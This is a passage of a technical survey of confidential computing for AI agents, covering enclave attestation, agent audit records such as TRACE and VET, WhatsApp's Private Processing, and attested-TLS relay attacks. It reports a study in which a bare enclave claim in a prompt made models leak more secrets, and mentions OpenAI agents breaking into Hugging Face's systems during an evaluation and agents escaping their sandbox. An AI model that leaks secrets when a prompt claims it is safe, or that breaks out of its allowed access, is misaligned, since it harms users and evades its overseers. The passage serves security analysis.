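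Stephenson and colleagues show the benefit with a simple model. Let ω be the idea's value with the buyer's investment, and α₀ω its value to an inventor working alone, with α₀ no greater than 1. Without protection, the buyer would take any disclosed idea for free, so the inventor discloses nothing and keeps α₀ω. In the enclave, the agents split the gain from the deal equally, and the inventor receives ω(1 + α₀)/2. If an idea is worth $100,000 with investment and $40,000 without it, the inventor gets $70,000 and the buyer gains $30,000.

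The calculation assumes that nobody breaks into the enclave. For valuable secrets, the paper suggests splitting the secret among enclaves run by different providers, so that k of them would have to collude to steal it. If p is the chance of detecting each provider's breach and C is the penalty, the secret is safe up to a value of

Φ = kC × [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] / (1 − p)ᵏ.

With three colluding providers, a 50% chance of detecting each and a penalty of $1 million, the limit is $21 million. The formula depends on an accurate estimate of p, and the penalty would do little to deter a provider that expected to leave no trace.

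### How ten models weighed the evidence

An inventor's agent should speak freely only in a genuine enclave, but a language model has no direct way to tell where it is running. It produces the same output on any machine and can judge only from the text in its context window. Bottazzi and Park (2026) studied this problem in *Security awareness in LLM agents* after an experiment with Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. They expected private negotiation in NDAI zones to produce more alliances, but the models formed fewer and weaker ones.

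In a March 2026 study, a buyer's agent asked an inventor's agent for the full technical details of an invention. The researchers tested ten models as the inventor's agent, with ten inventions and four conditions, and ran each combination five times, for 2,000 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 scored each reply from 0, if it revealed none of the secret, to 1, if it revealed all of it.

In the first condition, the prompt told the agent it was not in an enclave and its messages might leak. In the second, the prompt claimed the agent was in an enclave but offered no evidence. In the last two, the prompt repeated that claim and the agent had to call an attestation tool, which reported either success or failure. The table gives the average disclosure scores.

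| Model | Told no enclave | Told enclave | Attestation passed | Attestation failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Grok 3 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
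| Grok 4 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| All models | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.09 |

The unsupported claim alone raised the average from 0.30 to 0.45, so anyone who can write to the agent's prompt could get some models to reveal more by mentioning an enclave. A passed attestation added only 0.02 to the average, while a failed one lowered it to 0.09, below the level for agents told they had no enclave.

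Bottazzi and Park compare the two kinds of evidence with the index (s₃ − s₂) / (|s₂ − s₁| + |s₃ − s₂|), where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are a model's scores in the first three conditions. An index near 1 means that the model responded mainly to the passed attestation, and one near 0 means that it responded mainly to the claim. A negative index means that the attestation made the model more guarded. The index was 0.97 for Grok 3, 0.09 for GPT-5.2 and −0.81 for GPT-4o. The researchers conclude that models can reliably detect danger but cannot reliably verify safety.

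The figures support a somewhat more favourable reading. Two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, account for most of the negative effect. Without them, a passed attestation raised the average from 0.39 to 0.54. Unlike the second condition, the third also told the agent to call a tool and take the result into account, which may itself have made some models cautious. The last two conditions used identical prompts, so comparing them isolates the effect of the attestation result. Every model disclosed more after a pass than after a failure.

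Low disclosure isn't necessarily a mistake either. The agents sent only one reply, and a sensible negotiator might hold back details in a first message even in a perfectly secure room. The agents also had instructions to weigh progress towards a deal against the risk of a leak, along with a reminder that real enclaves have flaws. Opus 4.6, whose average disclosure never exceeded 0.25, may have withheld details as a bargaining tactic rather than because it doubted the enclave.

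GPT-5.2's score after a failed attestation is more worrying. It still revealed 44% of the secret on average, when it probably should have revealed close to none.

### Keeping the check outside the model

No model in the study ran in an enclave, and the attestation tool returned a prepared answer. The models could not check that answer, as would be the case in many real systems. The text "verified: true" looks the same in a model's context window whether a program checked a signature or the machine's operator typed the words.

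Ordinary code can do the checking instead, as the phone did before it released the mailbox token. The inventor's software would verify the enclave's signature and measurement from outside, and send the invention's details to the agent only if both were correct. If the check failed, even an agent that discloses information as readily as GPT-5.2 would have nothing to reveal. After a successful check, the model would still decide how much to tell the buyer, but that decision is about negotiation and doesn't require the model to recognise an enclave.

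The same arrangement would suit an agent that deals with other people's agents. Before acting on an investment assistant's answer, the user's software could check the attestation in about 5 milliseconds and discard the answer if the check failed. Someone would still have to decide in advance which filters are acceptable, and the assistant's advice could be wrong whichever filter it used.

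## TRACE and VET: records of what a delegated agent did

A user's software can check one outside agent before acting on its answer, but that agent may delegate work to others. Suppose a user asks a travel assistant for a refundable return flight to Lisbon costing no more than €300. The assistant passes the job to a flight agent, along with the dates and a payment token good for up to €1,000, but leaves out the price limit and the word "refundable". The flight agent finds a non-refundable seat for €480 and calls a payment tool, which charges the user's card.

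Suppose too that all three programs run in enclaves, and that each checks the attestation of the next before sending it anything. Every check passes, because the assistant, the flight agent and the payment tool are all running their published code on genuine hardware. The €480 is also within the token's limit. The user still ends up with a ticket they didn't ask for, even though nobody has attacked the system.

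The assistant was measured before its model wrote the message, so the measurement would be the same whether the assistant passed on the whole request or half of it. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes this as authenticating the container and not the content.

Forough and colleagues list attestation across a chain of agents first among six open problems in their survey. Omega partly solves this problem. Its agents include a cryptographic commitment to their full software configuration in messages to other agents, so the flight agent could identify the code that sent it the job, but it still couldn't detect that the job had lost its price limit.

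### Scope, freshness and revocation

Under the usual rule for delegation, each step may narrow the set of permitted actions but never widen it. Let S₀ be what the user allowed, S₁ what the assistant allowed the flight agent, and S₂ what the flight agent asked the payment tool to do. The rule requires S₂ ⊆ S₁ ⊆ S₀. In the Lisbon case, S₂ ⊆ S₁ holds because the payment is under €1,000, but S₁ ⊆ S₀ fails. The payment tool can test only S₂ ⊆ S₁. Nothing could test S₁ ⊆ S₀ automatically, because S₀ existed only as a sentence the user typed.

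OAuth handles a single step of delegation well. For longer chains, Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no production-ready standard let every service trace its authority back to the user. Services also have no shared vocabulary for permissions. If an airline's token allows "booking" and a payment company's token allows "charging", software has no general way to tell whether one permission is narrower than the other.

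Freshness doesn't pass along the chain either. By sending the flight agent a nonce, the assistant can verify that the attestation it gets back is new. If it forwards that attestation, the user can't tell how old it is, because the user didn't choose the nonce. The flight agent may also have changed its software since the attestation was made.

If the user cancels the trip, the assistant may stop at once while the flight agent still holds a working token. If each program checks for a cancellation only when it polls the one before it every ten minutes, the cancellation could take up to half an hour to get from the user to the payment tool. Short-lived tokens reduce the delay, but an agent that spends days arranging a trip keeps needing new ones, and the cancellation has to reach whatever issues them.

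Since these checks can fail, someone may later need to find out which step went wrong. This requires a record that the agents' operators can't change without being detected.

### What a TRACE record contains

TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, is a proposed format for such records. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, presented it in June 2026 and contributed it on August 25 to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. The Linux Foundation (2026) says OPAQUE developed TRACE with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research institute in Abu Dhabi, but TII (2026) describes Microsoft only as a supporter.

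The project's package page, *TRACE v0.1*, prints a sample record for an agent that processes payments and has made three tool calls.

| Part of the record | What the sample holds | What a reader also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A name for the running agent | A reason to trust whoever issues the names |
| Model | Provider, name, version and a hash of the weights | Evidence that this model answered |
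| Runtime | Type of enclave and its measurement | The expected measurement |
| Policy | Hash and version of the rules, marked as enforced | The rules themselves |
| Data class | The label "confidential" | The organisation's definition of the label |
| Tool transcript | A hash of the transcript and the number of calls | The transcript |
| Build provenance | The tool that built the software, and a hash | The source code, to judge its quality |
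| Appraisal | A verification service's verdict | Trust in that service |

The record also includes an issue time, a public key and a link to an entry in a public registry. The registry is append-only, so an operator can't replace an old record there without leaving evidence.

The runtime part contains the hardware evidence, which consists of the enclave's measurement and an address at the chip maker for checking it. A separate verification service assesses the evidence and adds its verdict. All the parts go into one signed package that follows the Entity Attestation Token, an internet standard for attestation claims. Version 0.1 supports Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's H100.

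According to *TRACE v0.1*, anyone can verify a record without contacting the company that issued it, which is useful to an auditor or a customer in a dispute. But the sample record gives the measurement and the verdict without the processor's own signed statement, so a reader who distrusts the verification service would probably have to obtain that statement separately. An offline check also can't show whether someone has since revoked the agent's authority.

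The sample's issue time, written as a count of seconds, works out to June 23, 2025, but the registry link is dated June 23, 2026. A real record with this error could still have a valid signature, so verifiers need to check the dates too.

In the Lisbon case, the flight agent's record would show which rules it ran under and how many calls it made. Together with the transcript, it would prove that the agent asked for a €480 payment. The sample has no field for the user's request or for the agent that delegated the job, so an investigator would have to get the original request elsewhere and match the records by hand. The Linux Foundation says the first version focuses on current agent designs and the format can evolve for multi-agent systems.

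### How far TRACE has got

TRACE's software library was downloaded nearly 135,000 times in ten weeks. This is weak evidence of use, since automated build systems often download the same package repeatedly. According to the June package page, TRACE is a developer preview that may change in incompatible ways before version 1.0. Its reference implementation is cMCP, the MCP gateway that can run in an enclave.

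It is also unclear which organization hosts the technical work. The August announcement originally placed it with the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) reports that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE later removed every mention of the coalition from their statements.

OPAQUE promoted TRACE by pointing to the incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security evaluation. OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, told Infosecurity Magazine that wide adoption of TRACE would let people limit what agents may do and prove afterwards what the agents had done. The claim about proof goes too far, because a transcript covers only the calls that pass through the program keeping it, and an agent that finds another way out of its sandbox may leave nothing in the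 record. Mboizi (2026), in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents*, more modestly says that a record can show that a particular workload ran under recorded conditions, but not that the model's decisions were correct, safe or legal.

### A model the enclave can't reach

The sample record names Claude Sonnet 4.6 and gives a hash of its weights. Anthropic doesn't distribute those weights, so an agent normally reaches the model through the company's API. As in the Proof-of-Guardrail tests, the agent's enclave can't measure a model on another company's machines, so it would have no way to check the hash. Anthropic could run the model in attested hardware and pass the evidence to its customers, but customers can't produce that evidence themselves.

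In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) look for proofs, which they call verifiable execution traces (VET), that work with such services without changes to them. They assume the attacker runs the agent's software and could swap the model, alter its inputs or invent its answers. They report that developers have already impersonated their own "autonomous" agents for financial gain.

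A record is independent of its host if a reader can verify it without trusting the person or company running the agent. VET starts with an Agent Identity Document, which lists the agent's model, its tools and the kind of proof required for each. The hash of this document is the agent's identity, so replacing the model or weakening a proof requirement changes that identity.

When the agent runs, it produces a trace τ, the sequence of model outputs, tool calls and replies. A verifier accepts a message only if it appears in τ, every step has a valid proof, and the steps fit together. If an attacker can forge proof i with probability at most εᵢ, the chance of forging at least one proof is at most ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ, which stays tiny for a trace of reasonable length. The proofs can rest on different assumptions, but then the trace is secure only against attackers that every proof is secure against.

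### Web Proofs and enclave relays

For the model, Grigor and colleagues use Web Proofs, which are notarised transcripts of ordinary encrypted web connections. A normal transcript proves little to an outsider because, as with a saved AttestMCP message, the agent's operator shares the keys and could have written the server's reply. A Web Proof brings in a third party, the notary:

1. The agent's software and the notary open the connection to the model company together. Neither can complete it alone.
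2. The software sends the prompt and reads the reply. The notary handles the traffic without learning its contents.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the transcript.
4. The software reveals the parts a verifier needs, such as the answer, and keeps the API key hidden.
5. The verifier checks the notary's signature, the server's identity, and that the request and reply follow the formats fixed in the identity document.

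The model company doesn't have to change anything, but the verifier has to trust it to run the model it advertises and trust the notary not to help the operator forge a transcript. Running the notary in an enclave makes such forgery harder, and added about 12% to the total time of a 32-message session.

An enclave can also act as a relay, forwarding requests to a web service and signing what passes through. This is faster, but the relay handles everything as plain text, so anyone who broke its confidentiality could read the prompts and API keys. Grigor and colleagues recommend the relay for public data such as prices.

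They also considered purely mathematical proofs of a model's computation, which they estimate multiply the running time by 100 to 10,000. Proving one output took around 15 seconds even for LeNet-5, an image-recognition network with about 61,000 parameters. Having a committee repeat each computation also takes a lot of computing, and it works only if every member gets the same answer, which isn't guaranteed with language models.

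### What the proofs cost

The table gives average times in seconds for a short message and reply. The Web Proof took longer as the conversation grew.

| Model | Direct call | Enclave relay | Web Proof, 1st message | Web Proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 |
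| Mistral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 6.03 |

Grigor and colleagues report that calls using Web Proofs typically take less than three times as long as direct calls. This is true of the first message with every model, but by the 32nd message four of the five models exceed that ratio, and Mistral 3B is nearly eight times slower. Each request resends the whole conversation, so the notary has more to process as the conversation grows. The later ratios somewhat overstate the slowdown because they use the direct time for a first message, and a direct call with a long history would also take longer. Summarising older messages would limit the slowdown.

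The team also built VeriTrade, an agent that trades cryptocurrency and attaches a trace to each decision. It fetches prices from CoinGecko and market sentiment from Polymarket through an enclave relay, then uses a Web Proof for the call that asks Claude Haiku 4.5 for a decision. Decisions averaged 5.8 seconds over 20 runs, compared with 4.2 seconds when the model call also went through the relay. The difference hardly matters for an agent that trades occasionally, but it would matter more for the Lisbon booking if the agents exchanged dozens of messages.

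### Genuine proofs of chosen answers

An operator who can't forge an agent's output can still run the agent repeatedly and publish only the output they prefer. Suppose a trading agent recommends buying a certain token in one run out of ten. An operator who runs it 20 times has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting at least one recommendation to buy, and can publish that one with a valid proof. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that operators can choose which outputs to reveal. They therefore claim only to authenticate an agent's outputs, and describe full independence from the host as a goal for later work.

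VET also has no freshness check, so an operator could present last week's decision as today's. Grigor and colleagues suggest adding trusted timestamps or public random values, which would show that a proof is no older than the value it contains. Publishing every run in a numbered log might expose some of the cherry-picking if the operator had to register each run before seeing its answer.

VET also covers a single model that calls its tools in sequence, and Grigor and colleagues leave chains of agents to future work. A VET trace from the travel assistant could prove that its model wrote a message without the price limit. This would help show whether the model or the assistant's operator was at fault, but only after the payment.

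### BlockA2A and the shared ledger

If several companies run the agents in a chain, each may object to another keeping the only log. BlockA2A puts the log on a blockchain, a ledger that many parties hold copies of and none can rewrite alone. It also uses smart contracts, programs that run on the ledger, to revoke an agent's permissions. Forough and colleagues describe using enclaves to attest which code is running and a blockchain to record what it did.

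This could shorten the half-hour delay in the Lisbon example. The user's cancellation would go on the ledger once, and the payment tool could look it up directly instead of waiting for the flight agent to pass it on. But the tool has to check a current copy. If it runs in an enclave, the operator controls its network connection and could give the tool a copy of the ledger from before the cancellation, which is another form of rollback. The ledger also takes time to confirm a new entry, and a payment could go through in the meantime.

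A ledger preserves false entries along with true ones, and it can't record an action that an agent never reports. It also makes privacy harder to protect, because even if the entries contain only hashes, their timing and the identities attached to them could reveal which companies' agents deal with each other. That may be a serious objection to a widely shared ledger for agents that handle medical or financial tasks. TRACE's public registry raises the same concern to a lesser degree.

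### Identity standards for agents

A record of who did what is of little use if several agents share one identity. If they share an API key, for example, a log would show that the key was used to make a payment, but not which agent used it. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys.

SPIFFE, the most mature standard, treats an agent like any other running program. It issues a short-lived certificate to a process after checking that process's properties, and the payments company Block uses it in production. The sample TRACE record uses a SPIFFE name for its agent. The certificate identifies the program at the other end of a connection, but if the service receiving the call then calls another service, the certificate on that second connection doesn't show who made the original call.

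AIMS, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), uses tokens that are tied to the agent's private key, like those on MCP's roadmap, and that require a new signature over each request. It also links each agent to a human or organisational owner. In April 2026 the draft's section on security considerations was still a placeholder that read "TODO Security".

Agent Name Service, which became a Linux Foundation project on November 10, 2026, ties agents to internet domain names and uses the certificates that websites already have. Its specification has seven documents, including ones on registration, public logs and how agents verify one another. Eleven organisations support it, and at least one agent directory can already check its identities. In the Lisbon case, the service could help the assistant confirm that a flight agent belongs to the airline it claims to represent.

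Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* specification deals with delegation directly by giving each agent's identity fields for its parent agent, depth in the delegation chain, expiry date and the reason for any revocation. The expiry date is blank by default, so the identity never expires unless a date is set. Microsoft's *AGT Conformance* adds stricter requirements, including signing keys sealed in hardware and the rejection of stale proofs when two agents connect.

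Other proposals are at an earlier stage. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a signed format for an agent's messages, tool calls and reasoning traces. Such a record would preserve the exact words the assistant sent to the flight agent, but it could also expose far more private data than the hashes in a TRACE record. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), an individual draft that the IETF has not endorsed, proposes tiers of trust for agents with different levels of verified identity. When Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the field, the US standards agency NIST had published only a concept paper on agent identity.

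The OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, has proposed tokens that name the user and the acting agent separately, so that an agent no longer appears to be the user. Another of its standards lets an agent request approval through the user's phone long after the conversation ended. A prompt showing a non-refundable €480 ticket would have let the user refuse it. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that approval requests can handle the number of actions autonomous agents take, so they may suit payments better than routine calls.

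## Private Processing: WhatsApp's enclave and its attested connection

Omega and AgenTEE are research prototypes, but WhatsApp already sends some of its users' messages to enclaves. WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so its owner, Meta, can't read them. A model on Meta's servers can therefore summarise a chat only if a user's phone sends it the text. Meta's Private Processing system lets phones send that text without letting Meta read it. The system runs models in confidential virtual machines on AMD processors with NVIDIA H100 GPUs.

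### What the phone sends and checks

Meta explains the design in a white paper, *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which it last updated on October 20, 2026. When a user asks for a summary, the phone goes through these steps:

1. It obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a real WhatsApp app without identifying the user.
2. It connects to Meta through a relay run by another company, Fastly. The relay sees the phone's internet address but can't read the request. Meta's gateway picks an enclave without seeing the address or knowing who the user is.
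3. It receives a certificate from the enclave containing an attestation signed by the AMD processor. It checks the signature, the firmware version and the nonce, along with a list of withdrawn software. It also requires proof that Cloudflare, another outside company, has logged the hash of each piece of software the enclave loaded.
4. If every check passes, it sends the messages over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.

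The second step makes it harder to target one person, because a Meta employee who had broken into a single enclave couldn't direct a chosen user's messages to it. For some features, later requests go straight to the enclave over Meta's network, which may reveal the phone's IP address. Meta then relies on random selection to prevent targeting.

According to Meta, the enclave keeps no messages after the session. The service that coordinates requests has no database, and the model's key-value cache lasts only as long as the request. In longer conversations, the phone resends the whole history with each request. An operator therefore has no saved conversation to roll back. Log entries can leave the enclave only if they match an approved pattern. Numerical measurements, such as error counts, also go to Meta.

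### How outsiders can inspect the code

Meta promises to release the programs behind the logged hashes to "eligible researchers", but keeps the model weights and system prompts private. Meta may withhold a program, typically for up to 90 days, if the program contains a security fix that a supplier hasn't announced. Cloudflare maintains the log as a simple list, without the cryptographic tree that some public logs use to expose deleted entries. Users can export a record of what their phone sent and which enclaves handled it, but they have to turn this feature on first.

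Before launch, the security company Trail of Bits spent twelve weeks reviewing the system and found 28 problems, eight of them severe. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes settings files that the enclave loaded after it was measured. A malicious insider could have used them to run hostile code without changing the measurement. The attestation also lacked a nonce, so an attacker who broke into an enclave once could have impersonated it indefinitely.

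Meta fixed 16 of the problems fully and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits found that outsiders still had difficulty reproducing the enclave's software exactly, which they must do to confirm that a logged hash matches code they have read.

### One tool and no credentials

Private Processing mostly answers requests. It began with message summaries and writing suggestions. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Private Processing also ran Incognito Chat, a text-only conversation with Meta AI, and that Meta had announced Side Chat, which gives private help inside an existing conversation.

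Web search is the only outside tool that Meta's white paper describes. The model decides whether a question needs a search and writes up to five queries of at most 100 characters each. The queries leave the enclave as plain text and go through Meta to a search company, without the user's identity. Users can see the queries and can turn search off. Meta describes no access to the user's accounts, no credentials and no lasting memory, so the system is much closer to a chatbot than to Muse.

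Meta argues that prompt injection can't expose data to outsiders because these features "do not share any data with anyone else". Web search is an exception, since up to 500 characters based on the conversation can leave the enclave for each question. Meta cites prompt injection as a reason for limiting the number of queries. But the queries go to Meta and a search company, so a stranger who planted an instruction wouldn't normally receive them. The sender of the EchoLeak email, by contrast, could receive Copilot's data directly.

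### The EFF's objection and Meta's reasoning

On September 18, 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published a critique of this approach titled *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026). Portnoy and Klosowski write that the mathematics of encryption prevents the company that carries a message from reading it, although nothing can guarantee what happens after the message reaches a phone. AI features blur the line between these two stages. Features that run entirely on the phone worry them less. When a feature needs a server, companies offer enclaves as the solution, but Portnoy and Klosowski don't accept that enclaves resolve the conflict between secure messaging and AI.

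Another critic, Knodel, notes in slides for a conference on privacy and public policy that the design of enclaves relies on hardware, while that of encryption relies on hard mathematical problems. Knodel recommends processing messages on the device whenever possible. Tech Policy Press' *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?* likewise concludes that enclaves can't provide the strict confidentiality of end-to-end encryption.

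Meta's closest published answer is in its white paper, where it accepts that enclaves are a different technology with different guarantees but says it intends to preserve the same level of privacy. It wants to improve privacy for tasks that a phone can't handle and that end-to-end encryption alone can't support. The features are optional, the phone sends nothing until the user acts, and a setting called Advanced Chat Privacy can keep a chat's messages out of AI features.

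Meta compares the enclave with an ordinary AI service that can read everything, which protects messages less well, while the EFF compares it with leaving messages on the phone, which protects them better. Both comparisons are correct, so the disagreement is partly about whether a secure messenger should offer these features at all. Consent also matters, because a summary of unread messages contains the words of other people who didn't ask for it.

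They also differ on how much trust in the hardware is acceptable. Meta's threat model excludes attacks on attestation that would need a chip maker's help, while Knodel treats reliance on hardware as a basic difference from encryption. The audit partly supports the critics, since mistakes in setting up the enclave had undermined its privacy. But encrypted messengers can have software flaws too, so the audit doesn't settle the question.

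### How attested TLS works

The third step of the WhatsApp exchange uses attested TLS, an extension of the protocol that encrypts most web connections. In the opening handshake of ordinary TLS, the client and server agree on a shared secret, and the server signs the handshake with the private key that matches its certificate. The certificate confirms the server's network name but doesn't identify the software it is running. Attested TLS adds evidence from the hardware that identifies this software.

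The attestation can come before, during or after the handshake. Meta sends it during the handshake, using a method based on *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018). That paper warned that a compromised machine might present evidence about a different machine unless the design prevented it.

In simplified form, the keys that protect the user's data are k = F(s, T), where s is the shared secret, T is a record of the handshake and F is a key derivation function. A typical attestation contains H(pk ‖ n), where pk is the public key in the certificate, n is the client's nonce and H is a hash function. This hash doesn't depend on s or k. The attestation shows that a genuine enclave presented pk, and the server's signature links pk to the connection. But anyone who has the matching private key can produce that signature.

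The client therefore relies on the attestation as evidence that a genuine enclave presented this key, but it has to assume that nobody else can use the key.

### A genuine enclave and the wrong machine

Muhammad Usama Sardar, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet studied this gap in *Intra-handshake.fail*, accepted at the 2026 ESORICS security conference. They used ProVerif, which, like Tamarin, searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) list the seven links they tested between the attestation and the connection in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*.

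| What the attestation includes | Where designers used it |
|---|---|
| The client's random number from the TLS handshake | No current product listed |
| A separate nonce from the client | No current product listed |
| An "early exporter", a value TLS derives at the start of the handshake | No current product listed |
| The server's public key | No current product listed |
| The separate nonce and the early exporter | No current product listed |
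| The separate nonce and the public key | Meta's updated design, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI 0.8.2 |
| The separate nonce, the early exporter and the public key | An earlier IETF draft |

None of the seven prevented a relay attack, in which the client accepts a real attestation from one machine while its encrypted connection ends at another. The second machine can read everything the client sends. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that this machine can also pass the requests on to the real enclave and return the correct answers, so the user may notice nothing wrong.

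The attacker has to be able to intercept the connection, but doesn't need physical access to the enclave's hardware. The attestation is real, unlike the forged ones in the TEE.fail attacks. The other requirements depend on what links the attestation to the connection. If the only link is a nonce, the attack works even if every key is safe, because the attacker can see the nonce and get a genuine enclave to attest to it. If the attestation includes the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key.

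An enclave should keep that private key secret, but the key can leak through a flaw in the code. It may also have come from outside the enclave, as Sardar (2026) notes. Poor random numbers could also expose it. Sardar and colleagues cite a fault in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which sometimes returned insufficiently random values while reporting success, but they don't claim that the fault exposed a key in any of these products.

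Cocos AI is a system for confidential computing on several parties' data. In *TLS and TEEs*, its makers, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, accept the finding and agree that their protocol depends entirely on keeping the private key inside the enclave. They stress that an attacker has to both break the enclave's isolation and intercept the connection, which is difficult on well-configured hardware.

Someone who can read a key from an enclave's memory can often read users' data there too, so relaying a connection gains them less. Relaying matters more when only the key leaks, or when compromising one enclave lets the attacker intercept connections meant for uncompromised ones. Meta and Cocos AI both create a new key for each connection, so one stolen key shouldn't give access to later connections.

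### What the CVE covers and how vendors responded

CVE-2026-33697 applies only to Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, on both AMD and Intel hardware, according to CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697*. Press coverage applied it to attested TLS in general. The flaw's severity score is 7.5 out of 10. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists measures that reduce the risk, such as updating the firmware, but no complete workaround.

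Sardar and colleagues reported the flaw in October 2025, and several other projects have since responded.

| Project | Response |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Published a warning in March 2026 and planned a stronger link |
| Confidential Computing Consortium | Archived its vulnerable example code on July 22 |
| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | Published a warning on July 29 |
| Privasys | Published warnings on September 3 and moved to attestation after the handshake the next day |
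| Meta | Updated its white paper in October without mentioning the CVE |

In September, Sardar and colleagues judged that both Contrast and Meta's system were still vulnerable. Meta's white paper considers an attacker who steals the private key of an enclave's certificate, and states that a nonce stops the attacker from reusing an old attestation. The nonce does prevent reuse, which fixes the problem the auditors found, but it doesn't stop a relay, which uses a new attestation containing the client's own nonce. Trail of Bits recommends a stronger method, in which the attestation covers a value derived from the handshake.

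Miladinovic and colleagues note that the audit didn't find the relay attack and attribute this to a lack of formal methods. Anjuna, a confidential computing company, argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the researchers broke one way of building the protocol, not the hardware or remote attestation as a whole. The results support this, since all seven links belong to designs that attest during the handshake.

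### The SEAT group's search for a fix

The IETF's Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) working group is developing a standard for attested connections. Sardar and colleagues took their results to the IETF in January 2026. One vulnerable draft was withdrawn by its writers on July 23, and some of them are still working on a successor that attests during the handshake and again afterwards. Sardar and colleagues object that the first attestation still isn't tied to a shared secret, and that the second would make the first unnecessary. The group is also adding formal verification to its process, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

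The main alternative is to attest only after the handshake. The two ends can then derive a value from the finished connection, and the enclave includes that value in its attestation. A machine in the middle has one connection to the client and another to the enclave, so the two values differ and the check fails. *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard of this type. Sardar therefore has a stake in the debate, although some co-authors worked on the withdrawn draft. The proposal reached its sixth version on November 2, but the SEAT group had not adopted it.

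This order creates a different risk, because the encrypted connection opens before the client knows what is at the other end. In the IETF's *SEAT* minutes from November 2025, Paul Wouters asked how a protocol could stop an app from using the connection too early. TLSLatch, by Gu and colleagues, addresses this by holding back outgoing data until it has verified the attestation. It also attests to the origin of the server's contribution to the shared secret, and requires no changes to the application or its TLS software.

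A third approach identifies the machine's owner. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that an organisation vouch for its own machines, so that clients can reject machines outside a trusted data centre. The paper treats including the server's certificate in the attestation as a strong link, whereas Sardar and colleagues found that a link to the server's key fails once the private key leaks. The two positions differ mainly in whether they assume the key stays secret.

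### Sending a credential over the connection

In the dentist example, the phone releases the mailbox token once the enclave passes its checks. If the phone sends the token over a connection that an attacker has relayed, the attacker gets it even though every check passes. Encrypting the token with the attested public key, as in that example, protects it against an attacker who has only relayed a nonce, but doesn't help if the private key has leaked.

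An attacker who gets the token can bypass the enclave and send requests straight to the mail service, so the enclave's policy engine can't block them and its log doesn't record them. Meanwhile, the assistant can keep moving appointments as usual.

It is safest for ordinary code on the phone to complete an attestation tied to the connection before sending any credential. If an attacker got past that check, short-lived tokens with narrow permissions would still limit the damage. Tokens tied to a key would also help, unless the attacker had stolen the key in the same break-in.

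These precautions are becoming relevant to more services. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing enclave-based processing of prompts. Miller also describes a campaign to plant fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watch for anyone using them. OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs models only in enclaves. Miller doesn't establish how any secrets leaked and reports no evidence of a relay attack.

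Private Processing doesn't yet handle credentials, so a relay attack on it would expose messages but wouldn't give the attacker access to accounts. The risk would be greater if Meta used the same kind of connection for its planned Muse Confidential VM, because Muse holds credentials.

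## TEE.fail: hardware attacks on attestation

A relay attack needs a genuine enclave to produce the attestation, but an attacker who has a processor's signing key can forge an attestation for any program, including one that never ran. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik announced that they had extracted such a key from a recent Intel server. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *TEE.fail* (2026) that the attack also undermined enclave protections from AMD and NVIDIA.

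### What the attack recovered

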